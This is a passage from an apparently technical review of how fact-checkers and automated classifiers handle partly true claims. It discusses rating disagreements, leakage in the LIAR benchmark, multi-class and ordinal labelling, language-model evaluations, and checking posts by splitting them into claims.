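Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, pointed out that the last figure was mostly a result of where Lim split the ratings. Lim had put both organisations' ratings on a five-point scale and then divided each scale into "true" and "false". No statement's two ratings were three or more steps apart on the five-point scale. But Half True and Two Pinocchios counted as "true", while Mostly False and Three Pinocchios counted as "false". A statement that PolitiFact rated Mostly False and the *Post* rated Two Pinocchios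 therefore got opposite labels, even though the ratings were only one step apart.

Amazeen had also used two classes but had grouped every degree of inaccuracy into one, which put the cut near the top of the scale. Disagreements among the middle ratings therefore did not count. Lim placed the cut in the middle, where fact-checkers disagree most. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two results, along with the different samples.

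*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), the published version of the work, is more favourable to fact-checkers. According to the summary in *Fact checking*, the two organisations had 77 statements in common. They gave the same rating to 49 of these (64%) and a close one to another 22. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of Half True and Mostly False.

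Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found the same pattern in statements by Donald Trump during his first presidency. The *Post* nearly always gave its harshest rating to statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but its ratings looked random for those that PolitiFact rated Half True. Across 109 statements, the correlation between the two scales was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match.

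One of the larger disagreements was over Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated it Half True because Trump had won one award, for giving away land in New York State after plans for a golf course failed. Both organisations had much the same facts but disagreed about how much credit the award deserved.

The two fact-checkers probably agree more overall than the correlation suggests, because the *Post* left statements it considered true out of its database. Markowitz and colleagues looked up the 64 statements PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True and found only one of them among the *Post*'s false and misleading statements.

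Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact and Snopes on a larger scale. Their software found 749 Snopes fact-checks from 2016 to 2022 that seemed to match a claim checked by PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating in 521 of these cases (69.6%). When the researchers merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, agreement rose only to 74.2%. They then read the 228 cases in which the original ratings differed and sorted them by cause.

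| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more specific labels, such as Miscaptioned | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were not really the same | 57 |
| Snopes had too little evidence, while PolitiFact rated the claim false | 13 |
| The two sites contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree almost perfectly, with one contradiction in 749 claims. This is a reasonable description of how rarely one site called a claim true while the other called it false, but it overstates their agreement on the middle ratings, because the 59 differences in focus are often disagreements about those ratings. For example, Snopes rated False a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, because the budgets for members' offices had gone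 up even though their salaries had not. A dataset that counts Mostly False as partly true would label this claim differently depending on which site it used.

The sites gave the same rating in about 75% of cases, excluding the 57 pairs that were not really the same claim. This figure slightly overstates how consistently the sites rate claims, because most fact-checks give a rating of False or Mostly False and two sites would often agree by chance.

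Fact-checkers at the same site may also rate claims differently. In an appendix on *Rating preference across authors*, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that some Snopes writers gave an unusually large share of extreme ratings, while others often chose Mixture. The writers may cover different subjects, so this doesn't prove that some are stricter. But if they do have personal rating habits, a detector trained on Snopes' verdicts could partly learn who wrote the article.

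### Coarse and fine scales for crowd workers

Fact-checkers' verdicts are scarce, so some researchers pay members of the public to label statements. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, tested whether the rating scale affects these labels. They chose 120 statements from PolitiFact and 60 from an Australian fact-checker, with equal numbers at each level of truth. Ten workers in the United States judged each statement on a three-level scale, another ten on a six-level scale, and another ten on a slider from 0 to 100, which gave 5,400 judgements. The workers had to find evidence with a search engine that excluded the fact-checkers' own pages.

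The choice of scale didn't affect the quality of the judgements. Agreement between individual workers was low on every scale, but their combined judgements matched the experts' fairly well once the researchers merged neighbouring levels. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) takes this as a sign that workers can tell true statements from false ones. It also cites La Barbera and others (2020), who found that workers preferred scales with fewer values and that their political background strongly affected how well they judged.

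These results support using coarse labels for crowd work, though not necessarily binary ones. If workers perform about equally well on all three scales, a researcher loses little by collecting finer judgements and merging them later.

Combining workers' judgements into one label also causes a problem for the middle class. Roitero and colleagues discuss a statement that six workers call False and four call True. The most common answer and the median are both False. Both would still be False if the other four workers chose Pants on Fire, although the workers' views would be very different from those in the first case.

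An average does distinguish the two cases. If the six ratings are numbered from 0 (Pants on Fire) to 5 (True), the averages are 2.6 and 0.6. But 2.6 rounds to Half True, a rating that no worker chose. A partly true label can therefore mean that people thought the claim was partly true, or that they disagreed about whether it was true at all. Researchers can tell these apart only if they keep the individual judgements.

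### What fact-checkers choose to check

Even if fact-checkers agreed perfectly, their verdicts would not be a representative sample of what people post, because they look for claims that seem wrong and rarely publish a finding that a claim is true. Lee and colleagues calculate that PolitiFact rated the claim True or Mostly True in 11% of its articles, and Snopes did so in 29%.

*Fact-check?* reports that 8% of 115,952 claims checked by 39 organisations were rated true, or 11% with Mostly True included. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. By contrast, of the posts that Grok rated either true or false when X users asked about them, it rated 51.4% true.

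The low share of true ratings comes from how claims are chosen, not from fact-checking itself. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked in the same collection as true.

Selection affects the middle ratings as well. LIAR-New has 237 Mostly False statements and only 99 Mostly True ones. Ordinary posts probably lean the other way, because people often get a small detail wrong in an otherwise accurate report. Fact-checkers have little reason to write about such errors, so a detector trained on their data will have had many examples of false claims that contain some truth, and few of true claims with a minor error.

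The same imbalance can make a detector look far more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose it flags 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. On LIAR-New, with Half True counted as false, about 98% of the statements it flags are false. In a feed where only 10% of posts are false, 33% of the posts it flags would be false.

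## How well classifiers recognise partly true content

Researchers have tested detectors on LIAR's six ratings since 2017. Detectors that receive only the text of a statement usually choose the right rating less than 30% of the time, compared with about 21% for always answering Half True. Some published scores are well above 40%, but they depend on data about the speaker that partly reveal the correct rating.

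### Choosing among several classes

The usual design for more than two classes is a single classifier that gives each class a probability and picks the highest.

A second design combines several binary detectors. In the "one-versus-rest" version, each of the six ratings has its own detector, which estimates whether a statement has that rating or any other. The program picks the rating whose detector gives the highest confidence score. In the "one-versus-one" version, each of the 15 possible pairs of ratings has a detector that chooses between the two, and the program picks the rating chosen most often.

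One-versus-rest can handle a middle class badly. Suppose a program reduces each post to one number $s$, which is low for false posts, high for true ones and in between for partly true ones. A logistic detector for the partly true class computes its probability from $ws + b$, so the probability either rises steadily with $s$ or falls steadily, and can't be high in the middle and low at both ends. A single classifier avoids this if it gives "false" a score of $-s$, "partly true" a constant 0.5 and "true" a score of $s$. "Partly true" then has the highest score whenever $s$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The problem is less serious for large neural networks because they compute many numbers for each post.

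Ordinal models make the order of the classes part of the calculation. A common version uses one score $s$ and a rising series of cut points $\theta_k$:

$$P(y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\theta_k)}}, \qquad P(y = k) = P(y \ge k) - P(y \ge k+1)$$

With three classes and cut points at −1 and 1, a post with $s = 0$ has a 0.73 probability of being at least partly true and a 0.27 probability of being true. That leaves a probability of 0.46 for "partly true" and 0.27 for "false".

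This model assumes that partly true posts lie between false and true ones on whatever the program measures. The assumption is reasonable for near misses if the program can compare the post with the facts, but doubtful for misleading omissions, because a post such as "The council closed the Northgate fire station last year" reads exactly like an accurate report.

### Six ratings from one sentence

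Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, introduced LIAR and published the first results on it. The best text-only program, a convolutional neural network that looks for informative short runs of words, chose the right rating for 27.0% of the test statements. Adding the speaker's party, job, past ratings and other details raised this to 27.4%, or about five more of the 1,283 statements.

In 2018, Karimi and colleagues reached 34.8% by combining several sources of information, including the reports that fact-checkers had written to justify their ratings. Such reports don't exist for a claim that nobody has checked. In the same year, Roy, Basak and colleagues reported 44.87% in *A Deep Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection and Classification*, using a network that took in the statement and everything LIAR records about its speaker.

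Classifiers that use only the text have improved much less. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, tried nine standard algorithms on the statements without any speaker data. The highest accuracy was 26.2% with six ratings and 62.4% with two labels. The two-label version counted Half True and everything above it as true, so always answering "true" would already be right about 56% of the time.

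One classifier, XGBoost, labelled 99.9% of the training statements correctly but only 24.9% of the test statements. It had memorised the training examples and learned little that applied to new ones.

### A speaker's record that contains the answer

For each speaker, LIAR counts the statements that PolitiFact has given each rating except True. Wang warns that these counts include the current statement, and that researchers must subtract it before using the counts to predict its rating. The counts in a later version of the data also include the current statement, according to the column guide in *The extended LIAR dataset for fact-checking and fake news detection*.

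The leak is worst for speakers with short records. If a speaker's record contains only one Barely True statement, the current statement must be either Barely True or True. If all five counts are zero, the current statement must be True.

Roy and colleagues don't mention subtracting a statement's own rating from the speaker's record, and they gave their network an extra input marking the speaker's most common rating. One of their examples shows the leak. Mike Berlon had claimed that Georgia has more Democrats than Republicans, which PolitiFact rated Barely True. His record contains a single count, which they list under "Pants-fire". In the dataset's own column order it belongs under Barely True, so the only entry in the record is the rating the program was supposed to predict. The program still predicted False, which shows that it didn't simply copy the record. Roy and colleagues attribute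 the error to how little history Berlon had.

Subtracting one statement doesn't fully solve the problem. Another example in the same paper is a radio advertisement in which Barack Obama attacked John McCain, his opponent in 2008. Its record lists 473 ratings of Obama. PolitiFact only began in 2007, so it almost certainly gave most of those ratings after the advertisement, and a detector working at the time could not have had them.

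In *To trust a LIAR*, Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues (2021) show how much the record contributes. They trained a small network on the counts alone, without the text of the statements. The table gives accuracy on the six ratings, and its figures for Karimi and colleagues are taken from Mifsud and colleagues' paper.

| Detector | Text alone | Speaker's record alone | Text and record |
|---|---|---|---|
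| Wang | 27.0% | not tested | 24.1% |
| Karimi and colleagues | 29.1% | not tested | 34.8%, with other data |
| Roy and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 44.9%, with other data |
| Mifsud and colleagues | 28.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% |

The record alone does almost as well as Roy and colleagues' full network. When Mifsud and colleagues shuffled the training statements so that each had the wrong record and rating, their combined detectors still scored between 44.7% and 46.5%.

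Mifsud and colleagues don't mention subtracting the current statement from the speaker's record either. Wang, who presumably did subtract it, found that adding the record made the text-only network slightly worse. This contrast suggests that the leak accounts for a good part of the high scores, but doesn't prove it, because the networks were different and a speaker's real record may also help.

Even a clean record would be a poor guide to whether a particular statement is true. Mifsud and colleagues collected 226 statements that went against their speakers' records, such as false claims by mostly honest people. The detector that used only the record gave the exact rating for only two of them. The researchers picked these statements to be difficult, but a fact-checker would particularly want to catch a false claim from a trusted speaker. Pelrine and colleagues note that PolitiFact doesn't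 choose statements at random, so a politician's record may omit many uncontroversial true statements. A new or obscure account has no record.

The text-only networks have a different weakness. One correctly predicted the label True for the statement that one in four homeless people on American streets is a veteran. It still predicted True after Mifsud and colleagues changed the ending to say that one in four homeless people "is not homeless".

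### Training on six labels to predict two

The most useful comparison of binary and multi-class labels is by Pelrine and colleagues, who left out the speaker data. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, once on LIAR's six ratings and once on two labels, with Half True counted as true. They then tested both versions on the two-label task, merging the six-rating version's answers into two labels. They also tested both on LIAR-New, with separate tests on statements that annotators had marked Possible, Hard or Impossible to assess as written.

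| Test statements | Accuracy after training on two labels | Accuracy after training on six labels |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| LIAR-New, all | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| LIAR-New, Possible | 71.9% | 79.4% |
| LIAR-New, Hard | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| LIAR-New, Impossible | 76.2% | 83.6% |

The network trained on six labels did better every time than the one trained on two, even though the test used only two labels. This is plausibly because binary training treats Half True and True as identical, and Half True and Barely True as opposites, while six labels let the network learn that Half True statements differ from fully true ones.

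The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. On LIAR, the difference is about 15 statements out of 1,267, which could be chance. On LIAR-New, it is more than 100 statements, but about 85% of that dataset is false, so a detector can gain accuracy by labelling more statements false. Macro-F1 also rose, from 0.603 to 0.640, but the same change could raise that score if the detector had been labelling too many statements true.

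The six labels helped about as much on the Impossible statements as on the Possible ones, so at least some of the improvement seems to come from better guesses based on wording or topic.

These results still support keeping the finer ratings in the training data, even for a detector that will output only two labels. Training with the six labels never worsened performance, and researchers who use PolitiFact's verdicts already have them.

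### Where to cut GPT-4's truth score

Pelrine and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the truth of LIAR's statements from 0 to 100. With a cut point of 50, its scores matched the binary label on 64.9% of the test statements. The best cut point on a separate set of statements was 71, and using it raised accuracy to 68.2%.

GPT-4 therefore rated statements as more truthful than PolitiFact did. If it gave the Northgate post a score of 60, the post would be "true" with the obvious cut point and "false" with the better one, 71. The exact value doesn't matter much, because in later runs the best cut point for the test statements was between 62 and 67, and using 71 instead lowered performance by at most one percentage point. But a middle score from GPT-4 clearly doesn't have to match the middle of a fact-checker's scale.

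When asked for a 0 or 1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 66.5% accurate. The June version was 56.0% accurate, which is no better than always answering "true".

Some of GPT-4's errors may not be serious. One of the researchers read its explanations for 20 wrong answers and found 13 of them reasonable. Often GPT-4 had given a score near 50 and PolitiFact had also found the statement mixed, but the binary test counted the answer as fully wrong because the two ratings fell on opposite sides of the cut point.

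When Pelrine and colleagues used all six ratings, every model did poorly:

| Model | Accuracy on six ratings |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 29.9% |
| GPT-4 | 28.1% |
| BERT | 28.1% |
| RoBERTa, a smaller version | 26.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 20.9% |

All of these models except GPT-4 were trained on LIAR. XLM-RoBERTa's score is exactly what a program would get by always answering Half True. For GPT-4, the team divided the 0-to-100 scale into six equal parts, which probably put it at a disadvantage, since an equal split had already worked badly with two labels. The team also suggests that PolitiFact's ratings may be too inconsistent for any program to predict well.

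GPT-4 did better than RoBERTa-large on the articles in the 2022 version of CT-FAN. With the classes false, partially false and true, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 71.4% and a macro-F1 of 0.586. RoBERTa-large, trained on LIAR's six ratings, had 50.0% and 0.365, so its training on short political statements was of little use on articles.

GPT-4's macro-F1 on CT-FAN was only 0.428 when the fourth class, "other", was included. The researchers counted every answer on articles in that class as wrong, which fixed one of the four class scores at zero. GPT-4 still beat the best entry in the 2022 competition, which had a macro-F1 of 0.339.

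GPT-4 is more than three years old and current models are far stronger, so these experiments are better evidence about labels and cut points than about what language models can do today.

### Half True as the default answer

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a detector recognises the middle ratings. Roy and colleagues report results for each rating, but their detector's inputs include the speaker's record.

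| Rating | Test statements | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 92 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| False | 249 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Barely True | 212 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Half True | 265 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Mostly True | 241 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| True | 207 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Half True has a respectable F1 and the highest recall of any rating, but the network labelled 554 of the 1,266 statements Half True, and only 193 of those labels were correct. It seems to have defaulted to this rating when the other evidence was weak.

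The network clearly performed worst on True statements, recognising only 29 of 207 and labelling another 89 Half True. Its True predictions were usually right, and Roy and colleagues recommend trusting them. That advice may not hold for new statements, because a record with no counts indicates that a statement is True.

### Partly true videos in Dari

In *DariMis*, Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) study a dataset in which the middle truth label is the most common. They collected YouTube videos in Dari, an official language of Afghanistan, by browsing channels and searching for keywords on subjects such as health, religion and migration. Native or near-native Dari speakers labelled 9,224 videos for truth and, separately, for potential harm.

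| Class | Definition | Share of videos | Share of the class with at least medium harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The main claim is false, fabricated or deliberately deceptive | 22.6% | 55.9% |
| Partly True | Accurate elements appear with misleading context, selective omission or exaggeration | 60.0% | 21.8% |
| True | The content is accurate, without material distortion | 17.4% | 1.0% |

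The harm ratings give a practical reason to use three classes. If a platform merged Partly True with Misinformation, only 31% of the videos in the merged class would be rated at least medium harm. If it merged Partly True with True, it would put 1,206 videos with that rating in the class it presumably takes no action on.

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 on the truth labels and found True and Partly True the hardest to tell apart. Baktash and colleagues treat this kappa as agreement on about 70% of the videos, and as a limit on how well any detector could do, but kappa corrects for chance agreement. If both annotators used the classes in roughly the proportions above, they would agree on 44% of videos by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they agreed on about 84% in total.

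The main detector uses ParsBERT, a version of BERT trained on Persian, which is closely related to Dari. It receives the title and description as separate segments so it can learn to detect when a sensational title doesn't match the description. It receives neither sound nor images, and about a third of the videos have no description.

Giving the detector the title and description as a pair, rather than joined into one text, raised recall on misinformation from 0.60 to 0.67 but lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.71. Macro-F1 hardly changed (0.727 and 0.728). With the pair, the detector therefore applied the misinformation label more often, which may be useful, but it was not better overall.

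The pair version had an accuracy of 76.6%. Always answering Partly True would be right for 60.2% of the test videos. The last column below shows the F1 score for each class if every answer were Partly True.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from always giving this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Partly True | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| True | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

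The detector has its highest F1 on Partly True, mostly because that class is large. Its F1 there is only 0.07 higher than that of a program that ignores the videos, compared with more than 0.3 higher on the other two classes. The detector's agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, is about 0.57, well below the 0.71 between annotators.

Most of the detector's errors involve the middle class, Partly True. The paper's text gives the share as 56.8%, but its error table shows that Partly True was either the correct label or the predicted label in 312 of the 326 errors (95.7%). The table must be the correct one, because its counts match the reported accuracy and recall.

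A high share of errors involving Partly True was to be expected, because a program that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would make about 86% of its errors there. More encouragingly, the detector confused True with Misinformation only 14 times in 1,393 videos.

Baktash and colleagues found that the detector flagged some accurate videos because their language was emotional and missed some misinformation because it was calmly worded. They suggest splitting the Partly True label into misleading framing and incomplete context.

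The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.708 for XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, but F1 scores of only 0.26 on Misinformation and 0.03 on True. Even a perfect score on Partly True would bring the macro-F1, the average across the three classes, to only 0.43. At least one of the reported figures is wrong, so the comparison with XLM-RoBERTa can't show how much ParsBERT's training on Persian helped.

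### "Somewhat True" claims

In *Beyond Binary*, Albertson, Latifah and Chen (2025) sorted PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024 into three classes: "Completely False" (Pants on Fire and False), "Somewhat True" (Half True and Mostly True), and "True". They sampled 2,000 claims from each class, so that no class had the advantage of being larger, and kept a fifth of the sampled claims for testing.

They left out claims rated Mostly False, partly because they considered those ratings inconsistent. This makes the task easier because it removes many of the claims closest to the line between Somewhat True and Completely False.

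The system searches the web for each claim and writes a short summary of what it finds about the event. In some versions, the language model Qwen2.5-14B then rewrites the summary to add or remove hedges such as "reportedly" and "suggests". A neural network compares the claim and its summary with similar claims and their summaries, then assigns the claim a class.

| Input | F1, True | F1, Somewhat True | F1, Completely False | Accuracy |
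|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Claim and summary | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Summary with hedges removed | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Summary with hedges added | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Hedges added, with a score for how hedged the summary is | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Summary cut down to bare facts | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The partly true class isn't always the hardest to recognise. When the claim is the only input, True is the hardest class here, as it was for Roy and colleagues and for Baktash and colleagues. This is probably because a true claim and a claim that leaves something out can have the same wording.

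When the detector also receives a summary of the event, F1 rises by 0.14 on True and 0.10 on Completely False, but by only 0.02 on Somewhat True, which becomes the class with the lowest F1. Information about the event can confirm or refute a claim fairly directly. To label a claim Somewhat True, the detector also has to identify which missing or inaccurate details matter.

Albertson and colleagues conclude that detectors recognise partial truth by its hedged language, but their results don't support this very well. Removing hedges also gave better results than the original summary, so part of the gain may come from having Qwen rewrite the text. The best result, including on Somewhat True, came from removing hedges, elaboration and context to leave only bare facts.

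They dismiss that result as misleading because the bare-facts version gave more "Completely False" answers, 307 compared with 259 when the summaries had added hedges. But those counts match the reported F1 scores only if they include just the correct answers. In that case, the bare-facts version found 48 more false claims, which for most purposes outweighs its 14 additional errors in calling true or somewhat true claims completely false (72 compared with 58).

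Qwen also adds the hedges to a summary of other people's reporting. They aren't in the claims themselves, so even a clear benefit from them would not show that partly true posts have a recognisable style.

### Evidence that already contains a verdict

The web search may sometimes have given the detector PolitiFact's own conclusion, which is also a possible problem with LIAR's speaker records. PolitiFact has published an article about every claim in the study, and Albertson and colleagues describe no step to keep those articles out of the search results, so the summaries may have paraphrased them.

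*Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports that the evidence attached to a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims can reveal the verdict, since it can include the fact-checker's own analysis, the definition of a rating, or even the rating itself. In *Where is Your Evidence* (2018), Alhindi and colleagues added PolitiFact's justifications to LIAR and found that they improved both six-way and two-way classification. Such justifications are useful for learning how a verdict follows from its reasons, but a new post doesn't come with one.

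Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full PolitiFact article for each statement in LIAR-New, and its macro-F1 with two labels was 0.986. When they cut the final verdict and everything after it, the score was still 0.907, compared with 0.605 when the March 2023 version of GPT-4 classified the statements without an article. A fact-checker's explanation usually makes the verdict obvious before it appears. The high score therefore shows that GPT-4 could follow a finished fact-check, which is much easier than finding the missing context itself.

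TRACER, a system Tang and others presented in 2025, looks for omitted evidence and works alongside existing fact-checking programs, according to Albertson and colleagues. It raised F1 on Half True claims by up to 0.16. That is much more than the 0.02 Albertson and colleagues gained on Somewhat True claims from an ordinary summary of the event, but the two studies used different data.

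## Labelling single claims or giving a score instead of a class

Every scheme described so far assigns one or more classes to the whole post. Researchers have also tried having a program split the post into claims and give each one a verdict, or give the post a numerical score that can be compared with the scores of other posts.

### Splitting a post into claims

The extended Northgate post reports a fire at the depot, puts 14 people in hospital, mentions that the council closed the local fire station last year, and adds that the council should be ashamed. A program that checks claims separately would process it in five steps:

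1. It extracts the claims. There are three, and the remark about the council drops out as an opinion.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "14 people are in hospital" becomes "14 people were in hospital after the fire at the Northgate depot on 3 March".
3. It searches for evidence on each claim, such as a statement from the hospital.
4. It judges each claim. The fire is true, the figure of 14 is false, and the closure of the station is true.
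5. It combines the verdicts into one result for the post, or shows them as a list.

If each claim in a post has its own label, no rule is needed to combine the labels, and readers can see which part of the post is wrong. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) object to automatic verdicts such as "half-true" because readers can't tell from them which parts of a claim are true.

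*FActScore* (2023), a method for checking text written by language models, combines the verdicts into a number. It splits a text $y$ into a set $A_y$ of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that a chosen source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The Northgate post would score 2/3. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the formula's assumptions, including that every fact is equally important. That assumption suits this post poorly, because the wrong casualty figure lowers the score as much as an invented fire would. An author can also raise the score by cutting the post down to "There was a fire", since the formula doesn't penalise omissions.

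Any result based on the share of true claims depends on how finely the program splits the text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison of splitting methods in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. Where they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more.

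Programs seem to make few serious mistakes when splitting text into claims. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of the 120 splits it examined. Five of these slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits hardly affected the scores.

Splitting a claim can also reveal differences that a single label would hide. *WiCE* (2023) uses GPT-3.5 to split claims from Wikipedia into parts, and labels both the whole claims and the parts. In one example, the two parts of a claim have different labels.

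### Whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate

Results are mixed on whether splitting claims into parts makes fact-checking more accurate. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a 2023 system called ProgramFC checked facts more accurately by turning complex claims into sub-questions and retrieving evidence for each. But *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller, specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost.

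*MiniCheck* accepted a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. Under this rule, long claims, like long posts, are more likely to be wrongly rejected than short ones. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported parts and its errors are independent, it would accept only 81% of fully supported claims with four parts.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tries to explain why some studies report improvements from splitting and others losses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a trade-off between gains in accuracy and the noise that splitting adds.

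The benefit of splitting a claim seems to depend largely on the evidence supplied for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), F1 on a dataset of Twitter rumours rose by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence. It hardly changed when all the parts shared evidence gathered for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding noisy parts with no evidence of their own lowered macro-F1 by 0.07. Splitting the Northgate post should therefore help if the program finds the hospital's statement for the claim about the hospital. It may do harm if the program searches once for "Northgate fire" and judges all three claims against the same few news reports.

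A program can also split a text too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes errors in which the program treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it because the evidence supported some of the parts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) proposes adjusting how finely a program splits each text, because a fixed method works poorly when some texts contain many more facts than others.

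### CommunityFact

In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) label individual claims from material on X. They argue that a single label for a whole post lumps together claims that differ in truth and hides which ones a checker gets wrong. Their dataset contains 15,992 claims about politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, each labelled true or false.

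The claims come from 11,545 posts with Community Notes that contributors wrote in 2025 and other users found helpful. GPT-5.5 used each post and its note to write claims that a reader could check without seeing either, then reviewed its own output. A claim counts as false if the post asserts it and the note refutes it, and as true if the note asserts or confirms it. The instructions exclude claims that depend on an image or video, so few claims involve text falsely paired with either.

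In one example, a post claimed that JPMorgan Chase had disclosed $4.875 billion in silver losses in a filing on 27 December 2025. According to the note, the bank made no such filing, and its latest one, from 8 December, didn't mention silver. The post and note together yield a false claim about the 27 December filing and a true claim about the 8 December filing.

The instructions are to pick the strongest false claim in the post and the strongest true claim in the note, if both exist. A true statement in the post gets a label only if the note confirms it, which note writers have little reason to do.

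Suppose a note on the Northgate post read, "Nine people are in hospital, and the council opened a bigger fire station across the road." GPT-5.5 would probably produce a false claim about 14 patients and a true claim about one of the note's corrections, but no claim about the fire itself. So although 62% of the claims in the dataset are true, we can't conclude that 62% of what the posts claimed was true. The dataset also can't be used to measure how often posts mix true and false claims.

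Singh and colleagues state that a report of somebody's claim is true if the note establishes that the person made the claim, even if the claim itself is false. A checker can therefore be right to label "A councillor said that 14 people were in hospital" as true, even though the post spreads the councillor's false figure.

Singh and colleagues set aside the 3,578 most recent claims for testing. They gave ten language models each claim and its date, and let some of the models reason at length or search the web. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the models. In the last column, the models could search the web and also received the links cited in the note.

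| Model | Claim only | With reasoning | With web search | With search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 0.70 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.61 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Without reasoning or search, GPT-5-nano did no better than always answering "true", which would give a macro-F1 of 0.39. Reasoning helped two of these models a lot and made two slightly to moderately worse. Even the worst model with search did better than the best model without it. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among the ten and would presumably score higher.

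Some of the gain from search may come from finding the notes themselves, which already contain the answer. The notes are public, and Singh and colleagues describe no step to keep them out of the search results.

The labels also contain errors. In an audit of 361 claims, the label always agreed with the note but matched the auditors' own fact-checking for only 90.3% of claims. If those claims are representative, even a checker that always agreed with the auditors would be marked wrong on about one claim in ten, so Grok's 0.86 may not be far below the score that checker would get. Some mismatches arose because GPT-5.5 had changed the strength of a claim, for example from "the highest" to "among the highest". Others involved contested questions such as the status of Kashmir.

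Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their two labels don't cover claims that are partly correct, unverifiable, or misleading without being strictly false. Splitting the post into single claims doesn't help to label such claims, including nearly correct ones such as "14 people are in hospital".

### When every claim is true

Splitting can also hide a misleading omission, which is a more serious problem. In the five steps above, the claim that the fire station had closed was marked as true, but splitting removed the connection with the fire that made the claim misleading.

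*SoK* makes the same point in terms of implicature: splitting a text into claims can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. The survey accepts this as a limit of formal methods, but a less important one for arithmetic. It cites VeriFin, which checks financial claims against filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92. Misleading combinations of true claims can also deceive language models, according to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026).

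Chen and colleagues cite a claim by Joe Biden that PolitiFact rated Half True because its statistics, though each correct, came from different periods and weren't comparable. Checking each figure separately would not have revealed this problem.

One solution is to check the implied claims as well. The ClaimDecomp dataset, built for this purpose, contains 6,555 yes-or-no questions about 1,200 complex claims from PolitiFact. Annotators read the fact-checker's paragraph justifying each rating, then wrote the questions it answers. On average, a claim has about two literal questions, which follow from its wording, and one implied question.

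For example, a Facebook post stated that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before Biden signed an order on electric vehicles for the government. One of the questions is whether the purchases were improper insider trading, and the answer is no. The post doesn't make that accusation openly, but implies it by mentioning the date.

For the Northgate post, the extra question might be whether the closure left the area without a fire station. The answer is also no, so the verdicts now cover the post's worst fault, and each question still needs only two possible labels.

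The difficulty is getting a program to generate the right questions. Chen and colleagues trained T5-3B, a fairly small language model, to write them and specified how many it should write for each claim.

| What the model received | Literal questions it recovered | Implied questions it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 74% | 18% |
| The claim and the fact-checker's paragraph | 95% | 50% |

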